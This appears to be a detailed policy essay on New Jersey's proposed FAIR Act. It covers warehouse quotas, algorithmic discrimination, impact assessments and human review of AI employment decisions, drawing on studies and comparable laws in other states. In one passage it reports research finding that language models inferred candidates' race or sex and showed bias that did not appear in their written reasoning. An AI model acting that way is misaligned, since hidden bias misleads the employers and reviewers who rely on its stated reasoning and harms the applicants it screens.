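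Amazon objects to the comparison. It prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 workers, because the buildings it includes average 1,400 workers. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of pace, because warehouses also differ in their machinery, shift lengths, goods and how completely they record injuries.

Amazon also points out that between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing at least a day of missed work fell by 75%, while its deliveries became faster. Amazon argues that this contradicts the report's main claim. But the company also says faster delivery came from storing products closer to customers and cutting out steps, not from pushing people harder. If that is right, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast warehouse staff were working. The falling injury rate does not show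 whether a faster pace injures workers.

Project Soteria, a study Amazon began in 2020, offers better evidence on cause. During the pandemic, the company temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed requirements and gave workers more time off. The study found that both policies lowered the risk of injury, and its team asked Amazon to make them permanent. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* recounts that company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity. Two years later, the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace for the jobs it had studied, but Amazon rejected that proposal too.

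Soteria examined what happened when a policy changed, which makes it more informative than a comparison between companies. But the pandemic changed much else in warehouses, and a study would have to separate those effects from the effects of the two policies. Amazon says its own economists found the methodology flawed. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team Amazon assigned to check the findings proposed workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury" as another explanation. A faster pace could still injure more workers even if some are more vulnerable.

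Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study from 2021, estimated that a worker who picks items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item counts as one movement, someone who picked 350 an hour would reach 1,940 after about five and a half hours, while someone who picked 100 an hour for seven hours would make only 700.

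A figure like this could be very useful under 2(h), because a court could compare it directly with a quota. But it marks where risk begins to rise, and an employer could argue that a slightly higher risk does not make harm "likely". Amazon describes Elderwand as a pilot of forced breaks that proved ineffective. That result would cast doubt on the breaks, but not on the estimate of how many movements are safe. The Senate report also found that short breaks had failed to reduce these injuries, and criticized Amazon for continuing to use them instead of limiting repetitions.

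The Senate staff interviewed 135 workers, and nearly 500 shared their experiences. Amazon calls such accounts unverified anecdotes from a tiny part of its workforce. Injured workers are probably more willing to come forward, so the interviews cannot establish how common injuries are. They are more useful for explaining how the pace of work might cause injuries. Workers described skipping safety steps, such as asking a colleague to help with a heavy item, to keep up.

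A case in Washington State shows how hard it can be to prove that a pace is dangerous. The state's labor department cited Amazon for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards, which come from movements and postures that strain the body. According to Amazon, a judge dismissed the citations after six weeks of testimony, ruling that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling did not establish that the pace was safe. A single worker suing under the FAIR Act would usually have far less money and expertise than a state agency.

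### Warehouse quota laws

By December 2024, four states had laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and the adverse actions they could face for missing them, according to the Senate HELP Committee. New York enacted its law in December 2022. In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its warehouse quotas, and the company responded that it had no "fixed quotas".

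The California fine shows that a state can enforce such a law against a very large employer, but not how often states do so or whether injuries fell as a result. To measure the effect on injuries, researchers would have to compare warehouses in states with these laws with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Disclosure alone might not change much, since a worker who learns that the quota is to seal 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, still has to meet it.

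The Senate report recommended a federal law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, that would go beyond disclosure by prohibiting quotas that prevent workers from following safety standards or from walking to and using the bathroom. A rule about bathroom time is easier to enforce than a general ban on harmful quotas, because an inspector can measure the walk and check whether the quota leaves enough time for it, without having to predict an injury. The proposal would also require OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, to set a standard for the hazards that cause muscle and joint injuries.

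New Jersey's own warehouse bill, S1435, went to the Senate Labor Committee on January 13, 2026, almost four months before the FAIR Act did. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would direct the state's labor commissioner to write rules for warehouse quotas. Workers would have to be able to sustain the required pace, and quotas could not keep them from meal breaks, rest breaks or the bathroom. Time spent following safety rules would count as productive, so a worker would not fall behind by stopping to fetch a required ladder. Workers who believed a quota had caused a violation could obtain a written description of the quota and their own speed data.

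S1435 would therefore have the commissioner decide much of what 2(h) seems to leave to courts. The commissioner would consider data on work rates, staff turnover and the effects of excessive speed, and consult employers, unions and independent experts. A worker could then compare a quota with a published rule instead of having to prove that the quota was likely to cause harm.

However, its quota rules cover only warehouses, while the FAIR Act's would also apply to call centers, hospitals and other workplaces. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* describes similarly broad state bills that cover every industry and companies of all sizes. Detailed limits are hard to write for so many kinds of work, because knowing how many items a warehouse picker can safely handle doesn't help determine how many patients a nurse can safely care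 for. New Jersey could keep the FAIR Act's general rule and let the commissioner set specific limits for the jobs where the evidence is strongest.

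## Discrimination and the assessment required before use

A quota that is the same for everyone can still push out older pickers more often than younger ones, and a hiring filter can reject more women than men even if nobody designed it to. New Jersey's ban on discrimination at work already covers AI, although FAIR Act NJ treats this as a gap in the law, arguing that humans may not discriminate at work and "the same should go for AI". But workers often cannot find out that software has evaluated them, and outsiders can rarely check how. The bill would change this more than it would change the law on discrimination.

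### The law New Jersey already has

The state's Law Against Discrimination prohibits employers from disadvantaging people because of race, sex, age, disability, religion and other protected characteristics. In January 2025 the Attorney General and the Division on Civil Rights, the agency that enforces the law, issued guidance on "algorithmic discrimination". Wisniewski explains in *Guidance for Employers on Algorithmic Discrimination in New Jersey* that existing requirements apply in full when public and private organizations use automated tools.

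According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes the Lead on AI Accountability in the Workplace*, the guidance describes how software can discriminate without anyone intending it. A developer may train a tool on data that are unrepresentative or reflect past bias. An employer may use a tool for decisions it was not designed to make, or use it on one group of people and not another. Employers can be liable even if another company built the tool and they do not understand how it works.

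The guidance gives particular attention to disability. Drawing on it, Fisher Phillips' *Top 10 Employer Takeaways as New Jersey Cracks Down on AI Discrimination* advises employers to check that hiring tools work with alternative keyboards and speech-to-text software, and to stop productivity trackers from flagging medical breaks as poor performance. If the warehouse worker had spent those 42 minutes treating low blood sugar instead of waiting for a conveyor, disciplining him for the low total could already be illegal.

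Much of the discrimination that software causes is likely to be *disparate impact*, in which a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Division's disparate-impact rules took effect on December 15, 2025. They largely codify a three-step test from the New Jersey Supreme Court, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025). The worker must first show that the practice disproportionately affects a protected group, and the employer must then justify it. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

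Morgan Lewis thinks the Division may focus on AI hiring tools, among other automated screening, and gives the example of AI trained on a mostly white, male workforce. Software that bases its standard for a good employee on such a workforce may favor applicants who resemble current employees, even if it has no data on anyone's race or sex.

A rejected applicant would struggle to use these rules because the first step requires results for a whole group of applicants, and the applicant knows only their own. New Jersey also had no general requirement to disclose the use of such tools when Fisher Phillips wrote about the guidance.

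### Traits unrelated to the job

According to Gelman, section 2(j) would bar employers from using their software to infer or make use of a person's protected characteristics, union membership, or any trait "not directly related to job performance". Existing law already prohibits most decisions based on the first two. The bill would go further by banning the inference itself. If an employer used software to guess from an employee's calendar that she was pregnant, it would already have violated the ban, even if it had not denied her a promotion because of the guess.

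The last category is the most far-reaching, and its limits are the least clear. Suppose a hospital ranks applicants for a billing job with software that gives lower scores to people who live more than 20 miles away, because past employees with long commutes were late more often. Distance has no effect on how accurately someone processes a bill. The hospital could argue that punctuality is part of performance and that distance predicts it, but that link is indirect, and the hospital can measure lateness directly after hiring someone.

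The hospital would have a better argument in the case of a surgical nurse who must reach the operating room within 30 minutes of a call, because travel time is then a condition of the job. Even so, a 20-mile cutoff is a poor measure of how long the drive takes.

Where people live often correlates with race, so a distance filter might also have a disparate impact. An applicant would need group statistics to show this under existing law, but under 2(j) could argue that the software used distance and that distance has nothing to do with the job. This could make some cases much easier to prove, if the applicant can find out what the software used.

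A predicted likelihood of quitting is a harder case. A call center that trains an agent for six weeks loses that investment if the agent leaves in the seventh, and it could argue that a person who has left performs no work. An applicant could reply that the prediction concerns how long someone will stay, not how well they will work. The software may base its prediction on an applicant's number of previous jobs, a résumé gap or the length of their commute. A gap may reflect childcare or illness, so the prediction could disadvantage women or people with disabilities.

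A court could consider whether the prediction relates to performance or whether the facts behind it do. If only the prediction had to, vendors could base it on almost any data. If every fact had to, few such products would pass. The software that predicts resignations from typing patterns may also cause them, since a manager who expects an employee to leave may deny her a promotion, and she may then leave as a result.

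Read literally, the rule could also prohibit practices that unions favor. Under many union contracts, employers assign shifts or decide layoffs by seniority. Length of service is not directly related to how well someone does the job, so scheduling software that applied the contract might violate the bill, which the unions support. An employer would probably argue that seniority is not a "trait". Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by exempting criteria in a collective bargaining agreement.

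Accommodating a disability creates a similar difficulty. To leave medical breaks out of a productivity score, software needs data on which breaks are medical, and it would then be relying on information about a disability. A manager could correct the score by hand, but a rule against discrimination should not make accommodation harder. The bill could let software use that information for an accommodation when the worker asks for it.

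Massachusetts House bill H.77, which has the same title as S.35, is narrower. It would prohibit employers from using a monitoring tool "in order to" obtain information about workers' health, race, religion, pregnancy and other listed characteristics. Employers would find that easier to follow than a ban on every trait unrelated to performance. But it would not stop software from scoring people on commuting distance, and it depends on the employer's purpose, which is hard to prove.

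As Gelman describes it, 2(j) covers what software infers or uses, not how its results differ between groups. A filter could use only job-related traits and still reject one group far more often. An applicant challenging that result would still have to rely on the Law Against Discrimination.

### Calculating disparate impact

Suppose 200 applicants from each of two groups go through a résumé filter. It passes 60 from the first group (30%) and 40 from the second (20%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.67. Under a common benchmark from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.8.

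Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If both groups had the same underlying chance of passing, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But this depends on the size of the groups. If 6 of 20 applicants passed from one group and 4 of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a difference like that would often occur by chance. One more pass in the second group would raise the ratio to 0.83.

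Very large employers have the opposite problem, because a filter can meet the benchmark despite a gap that chance could hardly explain. If a filter passed 6,000 of 20,000 applicants from one group and 5,400 of 20,000 from the other, the ratio of their pass rates would be 0.9, comfortably above the benchmark. At the first group's rate, 600 more people in the second group would have passed.

In the original example, the ratio of 0.67 would help a worker with the first step of New Jersey's test. It would not prove that the employer intended to discriminate, and it would not settle the other two steps. An employer hiring nurses can easily justify a filter that checks for a nursing license. A filter that rejects anyone with a gap in their employment history is harder to justify, and a less discriminatory alternative is easier to imagine.

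A ratio above 0.8 does not prove that a filter is fair. The software might pass both groups at equal rates while rejecting well-qualified people from one and passing poorly qualified people from the other. Detecting this requires comparing the filter's results with how well people can do the job.

### Tests of AI hiring tools

Researchers often test hiring software by giving it similar résumés under different names. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five language models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If the base hiring rate is 30%, a three-point gap gives a ratio of 0.9, as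 in the large-employer example, so an audit that applied only the four-fifths benchmark would miss it.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in interview rates when they made the task more realistic. They added details such as a company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The rates then differed by as much as 12%, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but no longer prevented it.

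By contrast, an earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models matching résumés to job descriptions favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in 11%.

These studies used different models and tasks, so their findings on which groups are disadvantaged need not agree. New Jersey's law protects white men as well as Black women, and bias against either group could be illegal. An employer therefore learns little from a general finding that AI is or isn't biased. Someone has to test the specific product the employer will use, with the instructions the employer will give it. Developers have since released much newer models, so the older percentages are a poor guide to what employers can buy at the end of 2026. Tests on fictitious résumés also don't show how recruiters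 act on the scores.

Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer a candidate's likely race or sex from clues such as a college affiliation, and that the bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. This would complicate 2(j), because an employer's software might infer race without the employer asking it to or seeing any sign that it had. The rule would not cover this kind of bias if it applied only to employers who meant to use the software that way. If it applied regardless of intent, employers would need technical tests to know whether they were complying.

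The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows how slowly an applicant's case can move. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, let claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software.

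In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had acquired.

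None of those rulings decided whether the software discriminates. More than two years after suing, Mobley had won only the chance to gather evidence on behalf of a larger group. If a public assessment of the software had existed when he applied, he might have had some of that evidence from the start.

### The impact assessment

Section 3 of the bill would require an independent impact assessment before an employer uses its software. Gelman writes that the report would go into a public registry kept by the state's labor department. Brodner describes obtaining the assessment as the employer's duty, so a company could not assume that its vendor had obtained it.

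Neither of them specifies what an assessment must cover, how often an employer must repeat it, or what happens if the result is bad. Those details will largely determine whether the assessment is useful. The definition of independence matters just as much, because an assessor who depends on the employer or vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient.

H.77 would bar people from doing the assessment if, in the previous five years, they had helped to develop, sell or use the tool, worked for a company that develops or uses it, or had a significant financial interest in such a company. This would exclude a vendor's former engineers. It could also exclude many people with no real conflict of interest, because if a tool had thousands of customers, anyone who had recently worked for one of them would be ineligible. It is unclear whether the fee for the assessment counts as a financial interest.

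A bill published by the New York State Senate offers one example of what New Jersey could require an assessment to cover. Under the bill, the assessor would have to consider how a tool might disadvantage protected groups after deployment and describe what could reduce the risk. If the assessor found a disparate impact or a barrier for people with disabilities, they would also have to judge whether the feature responsible was the least discriminatory way to assess a candidate. This requirement is close to the third step of New Jersey's disparate-impact test.

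New Jersey's assessment would also cover monitoring tools, so it could examine more than discrimination. In the warehouse, an assessor could check whether the system accounts for conveyor jams before calculating a worker's rate, and could compare the quota with the site's injury records. A study of pass rates by race and sex would not reveal a miscalculated rate or an unsafe quota.

An assessor might need to know applicants' race to calculate those rates, and many applicants decline to give it. Researchers sometimes estimate race from names and addresses, but 2(j) might prohibit software from doing so. The ban might not apply to the assessor's software because it makes no decision about any individual, but an explicit exception would remove the doubt.

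Assessing a tool before use can reveal discrimination before anyone loses a job because of it. But the employer has no results of its own yet, so the assessor may have to rely on data from the vendor's other customers. Combining those data can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose one employer's results are those of the résumé filter above, with pass rates of 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. A larger employer using the same tool passes 300 of 1,000 applicants from the first group and 290 of 1,000 from the second. Together they pass 360 of 1,200 and 330 of 1,200, or 30% and 27.5%. A report that gave only the combined ratio of 0.92 would not show the disparity at the smaller employer.

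A second assessment after a few months of use would reveal it. Repeated assessments would also cover changes to the software. A vendor may replace the language model behind a résumé screener without changing the product's name, and the first report would then describe a system no longer in use. But if every update required a new assessment, employers might put off useful corrections to save money. A sensible rule might require an assessment after any major change and otherwise at fixed intervals.

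Some of the oldest systems could avoid an assessment unless the bill requires one for continued use. For example, a warehouse that has run the same tracking system since 2020 might argue that it deployed the system before the law took effect.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *Artificial Intelligence Use and Fair Employment Practices* (2026) shows how easily the duty to assess can get lost in drafting. It defines an impact assessment as an independent auditor's evaluation that complies with a later section, but that section covers human oversight of monitoring data and doesn't require any assessment. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft. New Jersey's bill could end up the same way if a committee removed the costly duty and kept the related terms.

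### New Jersey's earlier bills

New Jersey lawmakers have tried for several years to require a narrower check, the *bias audit*. A4909, from the 2022–23 session, would have regulated the sale and use of automated hiring tools, according to Proskauer's *New Jersey and New York Introduce Bills to Regulate Sale and Use*. A3854, introduced in February 2024, had the stated purpose of minimizing discrimination in hiring, according to Fox Rothschild's *New Jersey Considers Restricting Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Hiring Process*. A committee later rewrote it to cover any machine-based system whose predictions or recommendations influence employment decisions. The New Jersey Legislature's text of that version defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes a rigorous assessment of the tool's impact on "persons of any category".

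Zwicker, the FAIR Act's lead sponsor in the Senate, also sponsored S2964, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning automated employment decision tools*. The bill's definition of these tools covers statistical and machine-learning systems that automatically filter candidates. According to BillTrack50, it would have required employers to post audit results on their websites and disclose their use of such a tool to candidates. The bill died when the session ended in January 2026.

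A successor to A3854, A2726, appeared the next day. It has the same title as the rewritten version and would prohibit the use of a hiring tool unless the tool had "passed" a bias audit within the past year, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A2726* (2026). BillTrack50 writes that the tool must "undergo" one. The difference matters because a tool can undergo an audit and do badly, while a requirement to pass would need a standard for passing.

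The FAIR Act's assessment is broader than these audits because it also covers software that monitors existing staff. But the older approach may protect applicants better in one respect, since A2726 would require employers to notify candidates at least ten days before using a tool on them. The FAIR Act's notice, as both Gelman and Brodner describe it, goes to workers and unions. Someone applying for a first job has no union, and 60 days' notice makes little sense for a vacancy that closes in two weeks.

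### What happened in New York City

S2964 followed the model of New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers there may use an automated tool to screen candidates or employees only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to DLA Piper's *New Jersey AI bias and non-disparagement laws would impose new requirements* (2023), published before enforcement began. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer posts a summary. The required calculation does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's lawsuit. The law does not set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates.

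For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, fewer than one in twenty, and the required notices from 13.

The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules generally cover a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or can override a human's conclusion. Proskauer had warned in early 2023 that a narrow definition might substantially limit the law's impact. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply and post nothing. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit means a violation, an exempt tool or no tool.

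New York's State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's 311 help line never reached the department.

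The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied. People cannot complain about a tool they do not know exists, and some who tried to complain would have reached the wrong office. A city inspector who finds no audit on a website faces the same difficulty as the students and has to ask the company what software it uses.

New Jersey's registry would be an improvement because researchers could search one database instead of 391 websites, and a report would not vanish when a company redesigned its careers page. If several employers used the same tool, a union could compare their assessments. But if an employer were missing from the registry, researchers could not tell whether it had no covered software or was ignoring the law. The written notice would help in the case of existing staff, since a union that received one could check whether a matching report existed. Lawmakers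 could reduce this uncertainty further by requiring large employers that use no covered tools to declare so each year.

Employers also appear less able to avoid the bill's assessment duty by arguing that a score is only one factor in a decision, since Gelman's description does not limit the duty to tools that dominate the decision. That could change after enactment. New York City's narrow definition came largely from the agency that wrote the rules, and employers would press New Jersey's labor department for a narrow definition too if it had similar discretion. A clear statement in the bill that it covers advisory software would make the duty harder to narrow.

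New Jersey would depend less on a single agency, because affected people could sue. The choice of assessor would remain a weakness if employers select and pay their own. An assessment showing a pass ratio of 0.67 would give rejected applicants public evidence for the first step of a discrimination case, so an employer would have good reason to prefer a less thorough assessor. The labor department could reduce that incentive by assigning assessors from an approved list, or by repeating a random sample of assessments itself.

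## Who makes the decision to hire, discipline or fire

An assessor can test a system before an employer uses it, but Section 9 of the bill would make people inside the company check the individual decisions that follow. According to Gelman, an employer could not base an employment decision "exclusively or determinatively" on AI output, and would need trained people to review that output, with the power to overrule it. Brodner calls this "meaningful human oversight". The campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ, promises that people will be "responsible for hiring and firing decisions".

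Most employers could point to a manager who signed the dismissal letter, so the effect of section 9 depends on what that manager has to do before signing.

### "Exclusively" and "determinatively"

In ordinary usage, a decision rests *exclusively* on software if nothing but the software's output was considered, and *determinatively* if that output settled the result, even though a person or other evidence also played a part. Gelman quotes no definition from the bill, and if the bill has none, the courts will have to supply one.

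Suppose a warehouse's software emails a dismissal notice to every picker with three warnings, and managers see the names only after the emails are sent. Any reading of section 9 would prohibit this because the software alone made the decision.

If the software sends the names to a manager first, and she clicks "approve all" without opening a file, the employer can say that a person took part. But she added no information or judgment, so the software's output still determined the result. The word "exclusively" might not cover this case, which is presumably why the sponsors added the second word.

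If a manager opens the scan log, sees a 42-minute gap and asks the shift supervisor about it, she is weighing the software's output with other evidence. She may still approve the dismissal, for example because the conveyor ran all day and the worker was asleep in the stockroom. Section 9 should allow that, since a reviewer can agree with software without depending on it.

Hiring filters are the hardest to classify. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, its software forwards 100, and a recruiter reads those 100 carefully and hires five people. The recruiter chose the five, but no person made a decision about the 900 applicants whose applications weren't forwarded. New Jersey's guidance on discrimination already recognizes this use of software. Mondaq's list of the guidance's examples starts with tools that determine "whether a human reviewer reads a resume". A Rutgers survey found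 that 63% of the state's employers use at least one tool to recruit or make hiring decisions, according to SHRM's *NJ Anti-Discrimination Law Applies to Automated Decision-Making*. The guidance defines tools so broadly that this figure can't show how many employers reject applicants without a person reading their applications.

If section 9 covers those 900 rejections, somebody has to look at them. At three minutes each, that would take 45 hours, and the company bought the filter to avoid that work. Lawmakers could treat filters that apply an employer's rule differently from filters that rank applicants. An employer that rejects applicants for nursing jobs because they have no nursing license has made the decision itself, and the software only carries it out. But if the employer rejects everyone a model ranks below 100th, it has not decided anything about the applicant ranked 101st. For ranking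 filters, the bill could let rejected applicants request a human review, which would take far fewer hours because most would not ask.

The definition of an AI output also matters. The warehouse's figure of 90 items an hour comes from simple division, so an employer might argue that no AI was involved. The Boundaries on Technology Act, a bill in the New York State Senate, would cover statistical modeling and data analytics as well as AI, if the output assists or replaces human decisions. New Jersey would need a similarly broad definition for section 9 to protect the warehouse worker.

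### When a score is the decision

Europe's highest court has already ruled on an argument that employers could make about filters. The European Union's data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to face significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. After a lender turned down a woman in Germany, she asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

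On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The judges also saw that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA could then withhold its method because it had decided nothing, and the lender would not know the method well enough to explain it.

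A hiring vendor's score can work the same way. If an employer interviews almost nobody who scores below 70, the score effectively determines the outcome for an applicant with 62, whoever sends the rejection. The ruling does not bind American courts, and "draws strongly" is looser than "determinatively", because a lender could draw strongly on a score and still approve a fair number of people with low ones. But a New Jersey court can still apply the ruling's practical lesson by looking at how often the employer departs from the score, rather than at who signed the rejection.

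### Forty-nine approvals out of fifty

Even that evidence can mislead. In a hypothetical example, software flags 50 workers for dismissal over a year, and reviewers uphold 49 of the dismissals. Later, someone who has not seen the software's recommendations reads all 50 files, together with maintenance records and supervisors' notes, and would dismiss only 35 of the workers, all among the 49.

Each of the 49 files has a signature. But if the fresh reading is right, the software made 15 mistakes and the reviewers corrected one, so 14 people lost jobs they should have kept.

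Careful reviewers would also uphold 49 of the 50 cases if the software were right in 49, so the 98% approval rate does not prove that the reviewers were careless. Only the fresh reading can distinguish good software from a poor review. An employer could reread just ten of the 49 upheld files, chosen at random, and have about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 14. Time records would also help. Reviewers who finished the 50 files in two hours averaged less than two and a half minutes on each, which is hardly enough time to call a supervisor about a conveyor.

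"Determinatively" has to cover those 14 dismissals, or it adds little to "exclusively". The other 35 are harder to judge. A court could ask whether the evidence would have led to the same result without the software, and if so, the 35 dismissals would stand. Or it could ask whether anyone exercised judgment, and if the reviewers had merely signed, all 49 would be illegal. Workers would find the second test much easier to use, because a time record can show that nobody read the file, while the first test requires them to prove what a careful reader would have decided. But under the second test, an employer might have to reinstate someone it had good grounds to dismiss, then dismiss that person again after a proper review.

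On a stricter reading, the software's output contributed to every dismissal, however careful the review, because nobody would have opened the 50 files if the software had not flagged them. That reading would stop employers from using software even to decide whose work to examine. The sponsors probably did not intend this, because they would have had little reason to require trained reviewers for outputs that nobody could act on.

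### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Section 9 relies on a trained person with authority to notice when software is wrong. The experiments give reason to doubt that the person will, although the results depend a lot on what else the person knows.

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen job candidates for 16 low- to high-status occupations. The candidates' résumés were of similar quality, and their names and affinity groups indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked without AI. Others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either neutral or favored one race to varying degrees. Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favored a group, people favored the same group in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations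 influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

The participants were study volunteers with no job or colleagues to worry about, so real recruiters might behave differently. The study still shows a weakness in reviewing one file at a time. Because the candidates were about equally good, a reviewer who checked any single choice would have found nothing to correct. The bias was visible only in the totals, so reviewers under section 9 would need to see totals as well as individual files.

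Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, which raised their likelihood of choosing candidates who did not fit the stereotypes by 13%. Training may therefore help, but a gain of that size would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Better software may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 résumés each with the help of algorithms of differing quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time and effort on the résumés and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Models are much better now. If reviewers pay less attention as accuracy rises, they could be even less likely to catch the errors that remain.

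Evidence from a real child welfare office is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and other records to compare with the score.

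The warehouse manager is in a much weaker position if she sees only a name and "90 items an hour". She needs the scan log, the maintenance record and enough time to read them, and it would help if she formed a view before seeing the software's recommendation. New York State Senate Bill S7623-B includes the reviewer's expertise in its definition of meaningful human oversight. New Jersey could add access to independent evidence, which seems to have mattered most in Allegheny County. It could also have the software's assessor test the reviewers by adding a few known errors to their files and counting how many they find.

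### When the human decision is worse

Employers can fairly reply that human judgment also has a poor record. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67, the same as for the invented résumé filter, though these employers had no language models.

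Managers may also make worse choices when they overrule a good test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave managers a recommendation, which they could ignore. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, but managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had mainly been using information the test didn't capture, their exceptions should have turned out better.

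That study measured how long people stayed, which is only part of being a good employee. It also dealt with hiring, where a manager may have met the applicant for half an hour. A supervisor who has worked with someone for three years knows much more. Mistakes also have different consequences, because a rejected applicant loses one opportunity among several while a dismissed worker loses an income.

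Software can also conduct the interview while a person makes the hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of those applicants were still in their jobs after a month. This arrangement could comply with section 9, since the recruiters weighed the interviews and test results themselves.

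But adding a person does not always help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Section 9 would require that reviewers be able to disagree with the software, but it would not set a minimum number of disagreements. An employer worried about biased overrides could record the reason for each one and compare overrides by race, sex and age, as it would compare the software's own results. If managers overrode the software's flags for 12 of 40 white workers but only 3 of 40 Black workers, the employer would need to examine the managers' decisions, and the Law Against Discrimination would apply to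 them.

### California's narrower law

California has already settled some of these questions, after two attempts. Senator Jerry McNerney's first bill, SB 7, passed both houses in September 2025. According to the California State Senate's press release, *CA Legislature OKs McNerney’s No Robo Bosses Act*, more than 550 "bossware" products were on sale, and such systems had led to mistaken dismissals. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it would impose unfocused notice requirements on businesses that used even harmless tools. The veto stood, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025).

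McNerney introduced a replacement, SB 947, on February 2, 2026, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that gives the output less weight has no duty to corroborate it.

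The corroboration could be weak, because a reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. In the warehouse, that data is the scan log. Adding up the scans again gives 630 items and 90 an hour, which would appear to confirm the software's figure. "Misleading" describes that figure well, but the reviewer would have to learn about the conveyor from another source. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That is sensible advice, but the law lists those sources only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

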